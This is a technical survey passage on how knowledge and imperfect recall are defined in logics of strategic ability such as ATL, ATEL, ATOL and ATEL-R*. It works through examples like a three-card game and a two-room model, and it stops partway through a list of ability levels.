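# Knowledge under Imperfect Recall in Logics of Strategic Ability: Why Observed Actions Matter as Well as States

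## Games, strategies and knowledge: the basic model

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for describing what groups of agents can bring about over time. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a computer process, a robot or a card player. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman designed ATL for open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on an environment outside their control (*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, 2002). Other logicians soon added operators for knowledge. The best-known extension is alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL), which van der Hoek and Wooldridge introduced in 2003. Its formulas can express that an agent knows a fact, or knows that it can reach a goal.

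In logics of this family, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Depending on the logic, a situation may be the present state of the system, the sequence of states so far, or that sequence together with the actions taken between states. This choice changes what agents know even in models with three states.

### Concurrent game structures

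The standard model for ATL is the *concurrent game structure*. As Bulling and Jamroga define it in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability* (2013), it consists of

- a finite set Agt of agents, numbered 1 to k;
- a set St of states that the system can be in;
- a set Π of propositions, such as "the door is open", with a function π that gives the states where each proposition is true;
- a set Act of actions, with a function d that gives the actions d_a(q) available to agent a in state q (there is always at least one);
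- a transition function o, which takes a state q and one available action for each agent and returns the next state, o(q, α1, …, αk).

All agents act at the same time. A *joint action* consists of one action for each agent. The current state and the joint action together determine the next state.

Bulling and Jamroga illustrate the definition with two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop with three positions. The states q0, q1 and q2 stand for the positions, and the propositions pos0, pos1 and pos2 are each true in the matching state. Each robot can push or wait. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays in place. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 0, and it moves in the opposite direction if only robot 2 pushes.

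Suppose the carriage moves from 0 to 1 and then stays there for a step. The *state trace* is the sequence of states so far, here q0 q1 q1. The *history* also contains the joint actions. Two histories fit this trace. In both, robot 1 pushes alone in the first step. In the second step, the robots both wait in one history and both push in the other. The state trace does not distinguish these histories, although each robot's second action differs between them.

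A history here is an alternating sequence of states and actions, as in *A Dynamic-Epistemic Logic for Mobile Structured Agents* (2012). Many authors use the word for states alone. Bulling and Jamroga do, and so does *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The term "state trace" comes from Ballot, Malvone and colleagues (2023), in *Capacity ATL*, a logic about agents who do not know which actions the others have available. Ballot and colleagues remark that ATL can work with state traces because the actions between states make no difference to its formulas, whereas their own logic needs the actions to determine what agents know.

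### What a coalition can enforce

The central operator of ATL is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of agents, or *coalition*. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ means that the agents in A have a strategy such that, whatever the others do, γ comes about. Here γ describes a course of events by means of a temporal operator:

- Xφ ("next"): φ holds in the next state;
- Gφ ("always"): φ holds now and in every later state;
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.

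Fφ ("eventually φ") abbreviates "true U φ". In plain ATL, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ stands directly before a single temporal operator, while the extension ATL* allows free combinations.

Alur and colleagues explain ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ as a game between two players. In every round, the protagonist picks an action for each agent in A, then the antagonist picks one for each remaining agent, and the transition function yields the next state. The formula is true in a state if the protagonist, starting there, has a strategy that guarantees γ is true of the resulting infinite sequence of states. If A is empty, the antagonist controls every agent, so γ must hold on every possible path, whereas a single path satisfying γ is enough when A contains all the agents.

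In the carriage model, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F pos1 is false at q0. Robot 1 cannot force the carriage to position 1, because robot 2 may happen to do the same as robot 1 in every round, and then the carriage never moves. The two robots together can bring it there if one always pushes and the other always waits, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F pos1 is true. Robot 1 alone can keep the carriage away from position 1, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 is also true at q0. It waits at position 0, where the carriage can then only stay or move to 2, and pushes at position 2, where the carriage can then only stay or return to 0.

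In the original semantics, a strategy for agent a is a function s_a that assigns an available action to every finite state trace. Its input contains no actions, not even the agent's own. A strategy for a coalition consists of one such function for each member. Its *outcomes* from a state q are the infinite paths from q along which the members follow their strategies and the other agents take any actions available to them. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true at q exactly when some strategy for A makes γ true on all its outcomes from q.

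### Four kinds of strategy

The original definition assumes that agents always recognise the state they are in. Adding an *observation relation* ∼_a for each agent a removes this assumption, where q ∼_a q′ means that a cannot tell q and q′ apart from its current observation alone. The relation is an equivalence, so it divides the states into groups that look alike to a. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* instead uses a function from states to observations, which is equivalent because two states look alike exactly when they yield the same observation.

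States that look alike to an agent must offer it the same actions, since otherwise the agent could tell them apart by the actions available. *I Would If I Could* (2026), a paper on logics in which agents gain and lose actions, describes this requirement as standard in the literature on ATEL.

An observation relation restricts the strategies an agent can carry out. Suppose robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2. It cannot carry out the plan "wait at 0, push at 2", because it cannot tell the two positions apart. A strategy is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart, so this plan is not uniform.

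Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, studied a version of ATL in which each agent has a given memory. Bulling and Jamroga take from that work the now usual two-letter classification of strategies, in which I means perfect information, i imperfect information, R perfect recall and r imperfect recall.

| Kind | An action for each | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| IR | finite state trace | no restriction |
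| Ir | state | no restriction |
| iR | finite state trace | same action on traces of equal length whose states look alike at every position |
| ir | state | same action in states that look alike |

The two kinds marked with a small r are *memoryless*, which is the extreme case of imperfect recall. Other cases lie between this and perfect recall. For instance, *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* uses strategies of bounded recall, which include the memoryless ones.

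With perfect information, memory adds nothing in plain ATL. Bulling and Jamroga prove that the same formulas are true under IR and Ir strategies, even in infinite models. With imperfect information, memory can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent walks from a hall to one door and then to a second that looks the same. The first door opens only if pushed, the second only if pulled, and the wrong choice jams the door for good. No ir strategy gets the agent out, since it would have to prescribe the same action at both doors. An iR strategy does, because the traces "hall, door" and "hall, door, door" differ in length and so can be assigned different actions.

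In this classification, "perfect recall" means recall of observed states, but some other work uses the term to include an agent's memory of its own actions. Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010), in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, count two courses of events as indistinguishable to a coalition only if its members also took the same actions in both. *Problems with the EFG formalism* (2019), which comes from game theory, likewise says that a player with perfect recall remembers their past decisions.

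An agent may be unable to find a successful strategy even if the strategy is uniform. Suppose the carriage is at position 0, and robot 1 pushes at positions 0 and 2 and waits at position 1. This strategy is uniform and keeps the carriage away from position 2. But robot 1 cannot tell whether the carriage is at position 0 or already at position 2. Bulling and Jamroga distinguish *objective* ability, where a uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state, from *subjective* ability, where a single uniform strategy succeeds from every state that looks the same to the agent. Robot 1 has the objective but not the subjective ability to avoid position 2.

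### What an agent knows

The observation relation also gives the simplest definition of knowledge. The operator K_a stands for "a knows that", and Bulling and Jamroga, in *Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus* (2011), state its truth condition as follows:

K_a φ is true at q if and only if φ is true at every state q′ with q ∼_a q′.

When the carriage is at position 0, robot 1 knows that the carriage is not at position 1 but does not know that it is at position 0. Anything an agent knows in this sense is true, because every state is indistinguishable from itself.

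Two further operators apply to groups. A group has *distributed knowledge* of φ if φ follows from its members' combined knowledge. It has *common knowledge* of φ if everyone in it knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end.

Dima and colleagues explain that putting K_a in front of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ does not express "a knows how" when the strategies inside ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ presuppose perfect information. Suppose a lock opens with a red button in one state and a green button in another, and the two states look alike to agent a. In each state some strategy opens the lock, so a knows that a strategy exists but not which button to press. Agent a knows how to open the lock only if one strategy works in all the states that look alike, which is what subjective ability requires.

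### Interpreted systems

A second way of modelling knowledge, from distributed computing, starts from whole courses of events. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi (2004) give the standard definitions in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*. At each moment, every agent has a *local state*, which holds the information the agent has then. The environment also has a state, which covers everything relevant that the local states leave out, such as messages in transit. A *global state* is the tuple of all these states. A *run* r assigns a global state to each moment 0, 1, 2, and so on, and a *point* (r, m) is a run together with a moment m. An *interpreted system* is a set of runs with a function that determines which propositions are true at each point.

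Let r_i(m) be agent i's local state at the point (r, m). Agent i cannot distinguish (r, m) from (r′, m′) exactly when r_i(m) = r′_i(m′). Agent i knows φ at (r, m) if φ is true at every point that i cannot distinguish from (r, m).

A concurrent game structure with observation relations is easy to turn into an interpreted system. The runs are all paths from all states, the environment's state is the current state of the game, and a's local state is the set of states that look the same to a as the current one. Under both definitions of K_a, a then knows the same facts about the current state. The local state could instead hold the whole sequence of a's observations, with or without a's actions, and the definition of knowledge would stay the same. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) goes further and makes each agent's strategy a component of the global state.

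Memory is also defined in terms of local states. Halpern and colleagues say that an agent has perfect recall if, whenever its local state is the same at two points, it has passed through the same sequence of local states on the way to each, ignoring immediate repetitions. Perfect recall therefore covers only what the local states contain, so an agent whose local states never record its actions can satisfy the definition without remembering any of them.

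### The two-room model

A minimal example for testing these definitions has one agent, a, and three states. In s0, the agent stands in a dark hallway between two rooms. It can go left to the left-hand room, sL, or right to the right-hand room, sR. In either room, its only action is to wait, which leaves it where it is. The proposition inL is true only in sL, and inR is true only in sR.

Both rooms are dark and look the same to a, so sL ∼_a sR. Agent a has the same single action in both, as the rule about look-alike states requires. The agent can tell the hallway from the rooms, so neither s0 ∼_a sL nor s0 ∼_a sR holds. Since a is the only agent, a joint action is an action of a. After one step there are two possible state traces, s0 sL and s0 sR, and two possible histories: s0, left, sL and s0, right, sR.

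Suppose a chooses to go left. It is now in sL, which looks the same to it as sR, but it got there by the choice it just made. Does it know which room it is in?

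## Knowledge read off the current state

*Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2002), the conference paper that introduced ATEL, defines knowledge by the observation relation alone. The agent that has just gone left therefore does not know which room it is in. The right-hand room looks the same to it as the left-hand one, and inL is false there, so K_a inL is false in sL. The agent would know just as much if it had been in the left-hand room from the start, because the definition does not take its route into account.

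The paper was about planning. An *epistemic goal* is a goal about what somebody knows, such as Bob knowing the combination of a safe. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F K_b φ means that coalition A can bring agent b to know φ, so a program that evaluates it in a model also determines whether a plan for the goal exists.

As a test case, van der Hoek and Wooldridge took two trains on separate circular tracks that share a tunnel with room for only one train. A controller operates the traffic lights. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel, and observes only its own local state. Using MOCHA, a model checker for ATL, they confirmed that a train in the tunnel knows the other train is not there, and that a train outside does not know whether the other is inside. State-based knowledge suits such questions, which concern what a component's present state reveals about the rest of the system.

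### Memory for acting, none for knowing

In ATEL, van der Hoek and Wooldridge kept ATL's strategies unchanged, so an agent can base its choice on every state the system has passed through, including states it could not recognise at the time. Its knowledge, however, depends only on its current observation, not on anything it observed earlier.

ATEL also lets an agent's strategy depend on differences between states that the agent cannot observe. In an example from *Knowing How to Play* (Herzig and Troquard 2006), a blind agent stands at a light switch and can either toggle it or do nothing. The agent cannot tell whether the lamp is on or off. The strategy "toggle if the lamp is off, do nothing if it is on" guarantees light in the next state. So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X light is true in both states, and K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩X light is true as well, although the agent does not know which action to take. Herzig and Troquard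 also describe two blind agents with a switch each and a lamp that is on exactly when the switches are in the same position. In ATEL, it is even common knowledge between these two agents that they have a joint strategy for turning on the light.

The lack of memory shows up in a formula from the fuller account of ATEL that van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) gave in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*. They suggested that perfect recall could read

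K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xφ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X K_a φ.

ATEL does not require that if a knows it can make φ true in the next state, it can also act so that it knows φ in the next state. The two-room model violates this condition. In the hallway, a knows that it can get to the left-hand room, but whatever it does, it will not know that it is there.

The blind agent also violates the formula when φ is "light". Memory would not help, because the agent has never perceived the lamp. The formula therefore tests for memory only if the agent could carry out the strategies inside ⟨⟨a⟩⟩.

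### Choices without names

An obvious remedy is to demand uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in states that look alike. The original ATEL models left no way to state this demand, because they contained no actions. Instead, a function δ mapped each state q and agent a to a set of choices. Each choice was the set of states that a left possible by making it. The sets chosen by all the agents had to have exactly one state in common, and the system moved to that state.

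In the two-room model, a's choices in the hallway are {sL} and {sR}. The agent would regard waiting as one action, but it appears in the model as two unrelated choices, {sL} in the left-hand room and {sR} in the right-hand room.

Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, used a small card game to show what this leads to. The deck consists of an Ace, a King and a Queen. The Ace beats the King, the King beats the Queen, and the Queen beats the Ace. Two players receive one card each, and player 1 may then keep that card or trade it for the one left in the deck. The better card wins. Until the game ends, each player sees only their own card. There are six possible deals:

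| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | If player 1 keeps | If player 1 trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | Ace | King | wins | loses |
| q2 | Ace | Queen | loses | wins |
| q3 | King | Ace | loses | wins |
| q4 | King | Queen | wins | loses |
| q5 | Queen | Ace | wins | loses |
| q6 | Queen | King | loses | wins |

Player 1 cannot tell q1 from q2, q3 from q4, or q5 from q6. In each pair, keeping the card wins in one state and trading it wins in the other. So any plan player 1 chooses for what to do with each card wins in exactly three of the six deals.

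Yet in ATEL, player 1 can force a win. Let q0 be the state before the deal. The strategy "keep in q1, q4 and q5, trade in q2, q3 and q6" always wins, and the definition allows it, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win1 is true at q0. Player 1 can distinguish q0 from every other state, so K_1⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win1 is true there too. Adding the knowledge operator does not help, because player 1 does know that such a winning strategy exists.

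To exclude the strategy, one would require player 1 to choose the same action in q1 and q2. But from q1, keeping leads to the final state q7 and trading to q8, while from q2, keeping leads to q9 and trading to q10. The choices are therefore {q7} and {q8} in q1, and {q9} and {q10} in q2, and nothing in the model marks {q7} and {q9} as the same action, "keep".

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge proposed in 2003 that a strategy should make the same choice after two traces that differ only in their last states, if those states look alike. When choices are sets of outcomes, no strategy in the card game can meet this requirement, because q1 and q2 have no choice in common. They also required that look-alike states offer the same choices. Taken literally, this second requirement rules out both the card game and the two-room model as models.

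#### A wrong verdict with complete information

The missing names are a problem even when all agents always recognise the state. Jamroga's second example is a system with one variable x, which is 0 in state q0 and 1 in state q1. A controller can either keep the value or let a client change it, and at the same moment the client requests 0 or 1.

To describe this system without actions, one has to work out the choices in q0 as sets of states:

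1. The controller can keep x at 0, so {q0} is one of its choices.
2. Each choice of the client must have exactly one state in common with {q0}, so each must contain q0.
3. The system must be able to move to q1, so some choice of the client must also contain q1. That choice is {q0, q1}.
4. The controller cannot have the choice {q0, q1} as well, since two states would then remain possible. For the system to reach q1 at all, the controller must have the choice {q1}.
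5. The client then cannot have the choice {q0}, which has no state in common with {q1}.

The controller ends up with the choices {q0} and {q1}, while the client has only the choice {q0, q1}. In this model, the controller can set x to 1 by itself, and the client has no influence. But in the system as described, the controller can only permit a change that the client must request.

Jamroga shows that four states are enough to avoid the error. They record the value of x and whether the controller preserved it or the client requested it. In this model, the controller can keep x at 0 but cannot force it to 1. The same method works in general if each state includes the joint action that led to it, but Jamroga does not recommend it as a solution. In model checking, the designer writes down a model that seems right and then evaluates formulas in it, and the two-state model is the natural one to write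 down.

### Jamroga's repair

Alur and colleagues had by then added explicit actions to ATL, and Jamroga did the same for ATEL. The repaired models are concurrent game structures with an observation relation for each agent. Two conditions make use of the action labels:

- If q ∼_a q′, then d_a(q) = d_a(q′).
- If two state traces look the same to a at every position, then a's strategy must prescribe the same action after both.

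The controller and client now need only two states, because "let the client decide" can lead to different states depending on the request. In the card game, "keep" is the same action whatever the opponent holds, and the winning strategy violates the condition on traces. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win1 is false at q0, as it should be. Player 1 can still win in coalition with the dealer, who can choose a suitable deal. Goranko's (2024) lecture course on logics for multi-agent systems includes the condition on available actions in the definition of the model.

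Jamroga warned that the repair was not final. Once the cards are dealt, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win1 is true again in each of the six states. In q1, for instance, the uniform strategy "always keep" wins, and the definition does not require it to win in q2 as well. Player 1 therefore cannot force a win before the deal, but is certain to be able to force one after it. Since the formula is true in all six states, so is K_1⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win1, which shows the gap between objective and subjective ability.

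The repair also leaves the definition of knowledge unchanged. Strategies may now depend only on what the agent has observed, but they can still depend on the whole sequence of observations, while knowledge depends only on the latest one. In the earlier example, the agent must push the first of two identical doors and pull the second. Jamroga's strategies allow it to do so, but when it stands at the first door, it does not know which door it is at.

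Jamroga used action labels to define *epistemically monotonic* agents, which use new observations only to narrow down what they consider possible. Formally, if the same joint action leads from q1 to q1′ and from q2 to q2′, and the agent cannot tell q1′ from q2′, then it could not tell q1 from q2 either. The agent in the two-room model meets this condition even though the two rooms look alike to it, because it enters them by different actions and the condition only compares transitions under the same joint action. So an agent can be epistemically monotonic and still not know which way it just went.

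### Why no ATEL formula expresses knowledge of one's options

Jamroga imposed equal available actions as a condition on models. Can an ATEL formula express the same condition? Van der Hoek and Wooldridge had suggested that it corresponds to

⟨⟨a⟩⟩Tφ ↔ K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩Tφ,

where T is any temporal operator. In words, a can bring something about exactly when it knows that it can. Ågotnes (2006), in *Action and Knowledge in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, proved that this is wrong, and that no other ATEL formula does the job.

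Ågotnes identifies actions from the agent's point of view. Turning a car key is the same action whether or not the battery is flat, although the motor starts only if the battery is charged. Conversely, two different actions may have the same effects in every state. On this view, an agent has complete knowledge of its available actions if it has the same action labels available in all states it cannot tell apart.

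The suggested formula can be false when agents have this knowledge, as the two dark rooms show. The only action in either room is to wait. In the left-hand room, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X inL is true because the agent will still be there in the next state, but K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩X inL is false because the agent cannot tell which room it is in. Ågotnes's counterexample uses the same two states and adds an idle second agent.

The formula also fails when it is restricted to outcomes that are not inevitable. Ågotnes considers this version, which adds the condition ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Xφ, to exclude cases like the left-hand room, where the agent would stay anyway and so arguably does not bring anything about. Suppose an agent has the actions α and β in two states that it cannot tell apart. In the first, α makes p true in the next state and β makes it false. In the second, both actions make p false. The agent knows its options in both states.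 In the first state it can ensure p, which is not inevitable, but it does not know that it can.

The formula can also be true when agents lack the knowledge in question. For example, two states may look alike although one offers only α and the other only β, with both actions leading to the same third state. If the same propositions are true in all three states, no formula distinguishes the two look-alike states, so the suggested formula is true throughout even though the available actions differ.

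Logicians often use a weaker notion of what it means for a formula to express a condition. They look at *frames*, which are models without the assignment of propositions to states, and ask in which frames the formula is true under every assignment. In this sense, the suggested formula does imply equal available actions, but only because it implies the much stronger condition that a can tell all states apart, in which case a knows every true fact. Suppose a cannot tell q from a different state q′, and let p be true at q only. Then ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(p U p) is true at q and false at q′, so a does not know it at q, and the formula fails.

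#### The proof

Ågotnes's general result depends on pairs of *equivalent* actions. Two actions are equivalent for an agent in a state if, whatever the other agents do, both lead to the same next state. Deleting one of them does not change the truth value of any ATEL formula. A strategy that prescribes the deleted action can prescribe the other one instead and produce the same paths. Formulas with K_a also keep their truth values, because the deletion does not change which states look alike to agent a.

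The agent has the same options in both dark rooms. If we add a second action, "sit", to the left-hand room only, with the same effect as "wait", the agent could tell the rooms apart by checking whether it can sit. But because the two actions are equivalent, exactly the same ATEL formulas are true before and after the addition. So no formula or set of formulas can single out the models in which agents know their available actions. Ågotnes obtains the same result for the older models without labels, using a different pair of structures.

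Ågotnes argues that the problem arises because ATL formulas describe future states without regard to how they come about. Jamroga's labels changed the models, but the formulas still could not refer to those labels.

### Formulas that name actions

Ågotnes therefore extended ATL and ATEL to the logics ATL-A and ATEL-A, in which actions may appear inside the brackets. The formula ⟨⟨send_i⟩⟩Xp means that p will be true in the next state if agent i performs the action "send", whatever the other agents do.

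The general form is ⟨⟨A,G⟩⟩Xφ, where G is a coalition and A specifies a non-empty set of permitted actions for each agent. The formula is true at a state if every agent has at least one permitted action available there, and G can choose permitted actions that make φ true in the next state, whatever permitted actions the other agents take. After that step, all agents may use any available action.

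Since the formula is false if some agent has no permitted action available, it can express availability. Let ⊤ be a formula that is always true. Then ⟨⟨α_i⟩⟩X⊤ is true exactly when action α is available to i. Complete knowledge of available actions becomes

⟨⟨α_i⟩⟩X⊤ → K_i⟨⟨α_i⟩⟩X⊤, for every action α.

Ågotnes proves that the schema "if α is available to i, then α is available in every state that looks the same to i" is true in exactly the models where an agent has the same available actions in states that look the same to it. Despite the added expressive power, model checking still takes only polynomial time, as it does for ATEL.

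The new formulas also distinguish several possible meanings of "i can open the safe". Let "dial" be the action of dialling the correct combination.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨i⟩⟩X open | Some action of i opens the safe. |
| ⟨⟨dial_i⟩⟩X open | Dialling this combination opens it, but i may not know that. |
| K_i⟨⟨i⟩⟩X open | Agent i knows that some action opens it, but perhaps not which. |
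| K_i⟨⟨dial_i⟩⟩X open | Agent i knows that dialling this combination opens it. |

Only the last formula describes someone who can open the safe on purpose. The last two formulas express what philosophers call knowledge *de dicto* (that some action is suitable) and knowledge *de re* (of a particular action, that it is suitable), respectively. Of the two, ATEL can express only *de dicto* knowledge. For the blind agent at the light switch, K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩X light is true, but K_a⟨⟨toggle_a⟩⟩X light and the corresponding formula for doing nothing are both false.

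ATEL-A can also describe what an agent will know after a particular action, using formulas such as ⟨⟨α_i⟩⟩X K_i φ. In the hallway of the two-room model, K_a⟨⟨left_a⟩⟩X inL is true, meaning that the agent knows going left will take it to the left-hand room. But ⟨⟨left_a⟩⟩X K_a inL is false, so the agent will not know it is in that room after going left. ATEL-A can express this odd combination but cannot avoid it, because it keeps ATEL's definition of K_a.

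### State-based knowledge in recent work

Logicians still use the state-based definition. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) applies it to games in which a runner tries to reach a goal in a network while an opponent, the demon, removes one connection per turn. A state consists of the runner's position and the remaining connections.

In one of Gierasimczuk and Thoft's examples, the runner sees only how many connections lead out of the current position, so positions u and v look the same. The runner can step straight to the goal from u, but from v it must first go through u, which gives the demon time to cut the last connection. At u, the runner therefore has a winning strategy but does not know it. Gierasimczuk and Thoft concede that this may make readers uneasy, since it credits an agent with an ability it is unaware of.

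Their other example raises the same problem as the card game. The runner first moves, unseen by the demon, to one of two positions that are each one step from the goal. The demon can cut only one of the two final connections and has to guess which. Yet under the original semantics of ATEL, the demon knows that it has a winning strategy. Gierasimczuk and Thoft call this counterintuitive and switch to Jamroga's semantics, under which the demon has no such strategy. They attribute the problem to the original design of ATEL, which put knowledge "on top of" ATL without considering whether agents know enough to carry out their strategies.

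They let agents be uncertain about states rather than about the past because, they explain, classical sabotage games are history-free, so much can be said without referring to earlier moves. Their strategies are also memoryless, which avoids the mismatch in ATEL, where strategies can use the full history but knowledge depends only on the current state. They leave strategies with memory to future work. A demon that sees the network loses little by having no memory, because every connection it has removed is missing from the current state. It can therefore tell which connections it removed, but not in what order.

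## Knowledge read off the sequence of past states

A state does not fully describe the situation of an agent that remembers. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) based two logics on this point in *Agents That Know How to Play*. They argued that an agent should have the same memory for acting and for knowing, so if it can base its actions on the sequence of states so far, its knowledge should draw on that sequence too.

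*Using Multiple Models of Reality* (Jamroga 2004), a doctoral thesis that covers the same logics, explains where the confusion in ATEL probably came from. Game theorists usually represent a game as a tree, where only one path leads to each node, so the node determines the past. A concurrent game structure is more compact, and different pasts can lead to the same state. One gets a tree only by unfolding the structure from a starting state, and each node of that tree is a state trace.

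The observation relation can be extended to this tree in two ways. The first requires only the last states of two traces to look alike. An agent that has stayed in q0 for a step then cannot tell the trace q0 q0 from the trace q0, so it does not notice that a step has passed. The second requires the traces to look alike at every position, so the agent at least knows how many steps have passed. ATEL defines knowledge in the first way, although its strategies presuppose the second.

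### Comparing state traces

Let λ[i] be the state at position i of a trace λ, counting from 0. Two state traces λ and λ′ are *indistinguishable* to agent a, written λ ≈_a λ′, if they have the same length and λ[i] ∼_a λ′[i] for every position i. Jamroga's repair of ATEL already used this relation to restrict strategies, and the new step was to also define knowledge by it.

The truth of a formula can now depend on the past, so it has to be evaluated at a position n on an infinite path Λ. Writing Λ[0..n] for the trace from position 0 to position n, the truth condition is:

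K_a φ is true at (Λ, n) if and only if φ is true at (Λ′, n) for every path Λ′ with Λ′[0..n] ≈_a Λ[0..n].

The paths Λ′ must match Λ only up to position n. After that they may continue in any way the model allows, so K_a Fφ means that, as far as a can tell, φ is bound to hold eventually.

The agent walks from a hall to one door and then to a second that looks the same. At the first door, its trace is "hall, first door". No other trace of this length starts in the hall, so the agent knows which door it is at, which it did not know under the state-based definition.

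Remembering states does not always help. In one of Jamroga's examples, a client and a server can each observe only part of a variable's value, and the system can move from any value to any other in a single step, so an agent's past observations rule out nothing about the present value. Nor does it help in the two-room model, because the sequences s0 sL and s0 sR look alike at both positions and differ only in the action between the states.

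### ATOL and ATEL-R*

Jamroga and van der Hoek's Alternating-time Temporal Observational Logic (ATOL) is for agents with no recall, and their Alternating-time Temporal Epistemic Logic with Recall (ATEL-R*) is for agents that remember every state they have observed.

| | ATOL | ATEL-R* |
|---|---|---|
| Operator for one agent | Obs_a φ: "a observes that φ" | K_a φ: "a knows that φ" |
| Where a formula is true or false | at a state | at a position on a path |
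| What has to look alike | the current states | the state traces, position by position |
| Strategies | uniform, one action for each state | uniform, one action for each state trace |
| Operators for the past | none | X⁻¹ ("previously") and S ("since") |

Obs_a has the same truth condition that K_a had in ATEL. The new name makes clear that the operator covers only what the agent can observe at the current moment, including its own internal state. ATEL-R* also contains the operators of ATOL, so one can compare what an agent observes with what it knows in a single formula.

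The formula X⁻¹φ is true at position n if n is greater than 0 and φ was true at position n − 1. The formula φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at some moment up to now and φ has been true at every moment since. Jamroga suspects that these operators do not make the language more expressive, but they make statements about the past easier to write.

A new version of the two-train example shows what recall adds. The controller now observes only which trains are away. It cannot observe a crash, and if one train is in the tunnel while the other is waiting, it cannot tell which is which. Without recall, it must give the green light to the same train in both cases, and in one of them this sends the waiting train into an occupied tunnel. With recall, the controller can prevent a crash if both trains are away at first and never arrive at the same moment. It gives the green light to the train that arrives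 first and switches only when that train is away again.

### From earlier knowledge to present knowledge

Two traces look alike to an agent up to position n exactly when they look alike up to position n − 1 and their last states look alike. Jamroga uses this to show that an agent's present knowledge depends only on its present observation and what it knew one step earlier.

Suppose that for every state q there is a proposition α_q that is true only at q. The formula ¬Obs_a ¬α_q is then true in exactly those states that look like q to a. Call it like_q. If the current state is q and at least one step has passed, then

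K_a φ ↔ Obs_a like_q ∧ X⁻¹ K_a X(like_q → φ).

The first part on the right describes what a observes now. The second means that, a step earlier, a knew that φ would be true if the next state looked like q. At the start of a path there is no earlier knowledge, and for facts about the present, knowing is the same as observing.

Jamroga's illustration has eight states, q1 to q8. The states q1 and q2 look alike to the agent, and from either of them the system can move only to q5 or q6. The states q6 and q7 also look alike, but p is true at q6 and false at q7. Suppose the system goes from q2 to q6:

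1. In q2, the agent knows that it is in q1 or q2, so it knows that the next state will be q5 or q6.
2. In q6, it observes that it is in q6 or q7.
3. Only q6 fits both, so the agent knows p.

At q6, then, K_a p is true and Obs_a p is false. Jamroga gives two versions of the system. In the first, p is the only proposition, so the language cannot describe the differences the agent can see. The second adds names for the states, which makes the reduction possible.

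The reduction also suggests a way to compute what an agent knows about the present. The algorithm keeps a list of the states the agent considers possible. After each step, it replaces these states with all their successors, then deletes the successors that do not fit the new observation.

Such a list is not enough for knowledge about the past, as Bollig (2026) points out in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*. Bollig studies observers that see only part of what a system does and infer earlier events, for instance to diagnose a fault. Two traces that an observer cannot distinguish can end in the same state although an alarm went off earlier in only one of them. The algorithm therefore tracks both the possible states and which formulas about the past hold.

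### Remembering the last n states

ATOL can also describe agents that remember a fixed number of states, if we enlarge the model. For an agent that remembers two states, the states of the new model are pairs (p, q), where q is the current state of the old model and p is the state before it. The first moment has no predecessor, so it needs states of its own. If a joint action leads from q to r in the old model, it leads from (p, q) to (q, r) in the new one. The pairs (p, q) and (p′, q′) look alike to agent a if p ∼_a p′ and q ∼_a q′. An agent with no recall in the new model then has the same abilities and knowledge as an agent that remembers two states in the old one.

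The agent at the doors needs only the last two states to tell the doors apart. The pairs (hall, first door) and (first door, second door) look different to the agent because the hall does not look like a door. With a memoryless strategy in the new model, the agent can therefore push the first door and pull the second.

The new model can be much larger than the original, with up to 100,000 states for ten original states and a memory of five. Jamroga adds that one seldom knows which observations an agent will choose to keep, and that some agents can extend their memory when they need to. In such cases, perfect recall is a convenient upper limit, although it overstates what agents remember.

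*Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022), which analyses a voting protocol, likewise obtains a fixed depth of recall by adding variables to the states. The states in its model record everything the voters have observed, so memoryless strategies suffice. Perfect recall is the limiting case, where memoryless strategies are used on the whole unfolded tree.

An agent with finite memory need not use it to store the most recent states. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the usual definition lets a strategy depend on the last k observations, but the paper uses a finite-state device instead. A device with two internal states can permanently record whether a lamp has flashed, whereas an agent that keeps the last k observations eventually loses this information. Vester's *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) showed that ATL with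 bounded or finite memory differs from both the memoryless and the perfect-recall versions.

### Knowing that a strategy works and knowing which

Even an agent that remembers everything may not know which strategy to use. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes give the example of a robber who stands in front of a safe without knowing the code. The distinction between *de dicto* and *de re* knowledge, which ATEL-A could express for single actions, also applies to whole strategies.

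Let [s]Φ mean that strategy s guarantees Φ. One can then distinguish four levels of ability, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Some rule for behaviour guarantees Φ, but a may be unable to follow it, like "type whatever the code is".
2. ∃s [s]Φ: some uniform strategy guarantees Φ, but a may not know this. This is objective ability.
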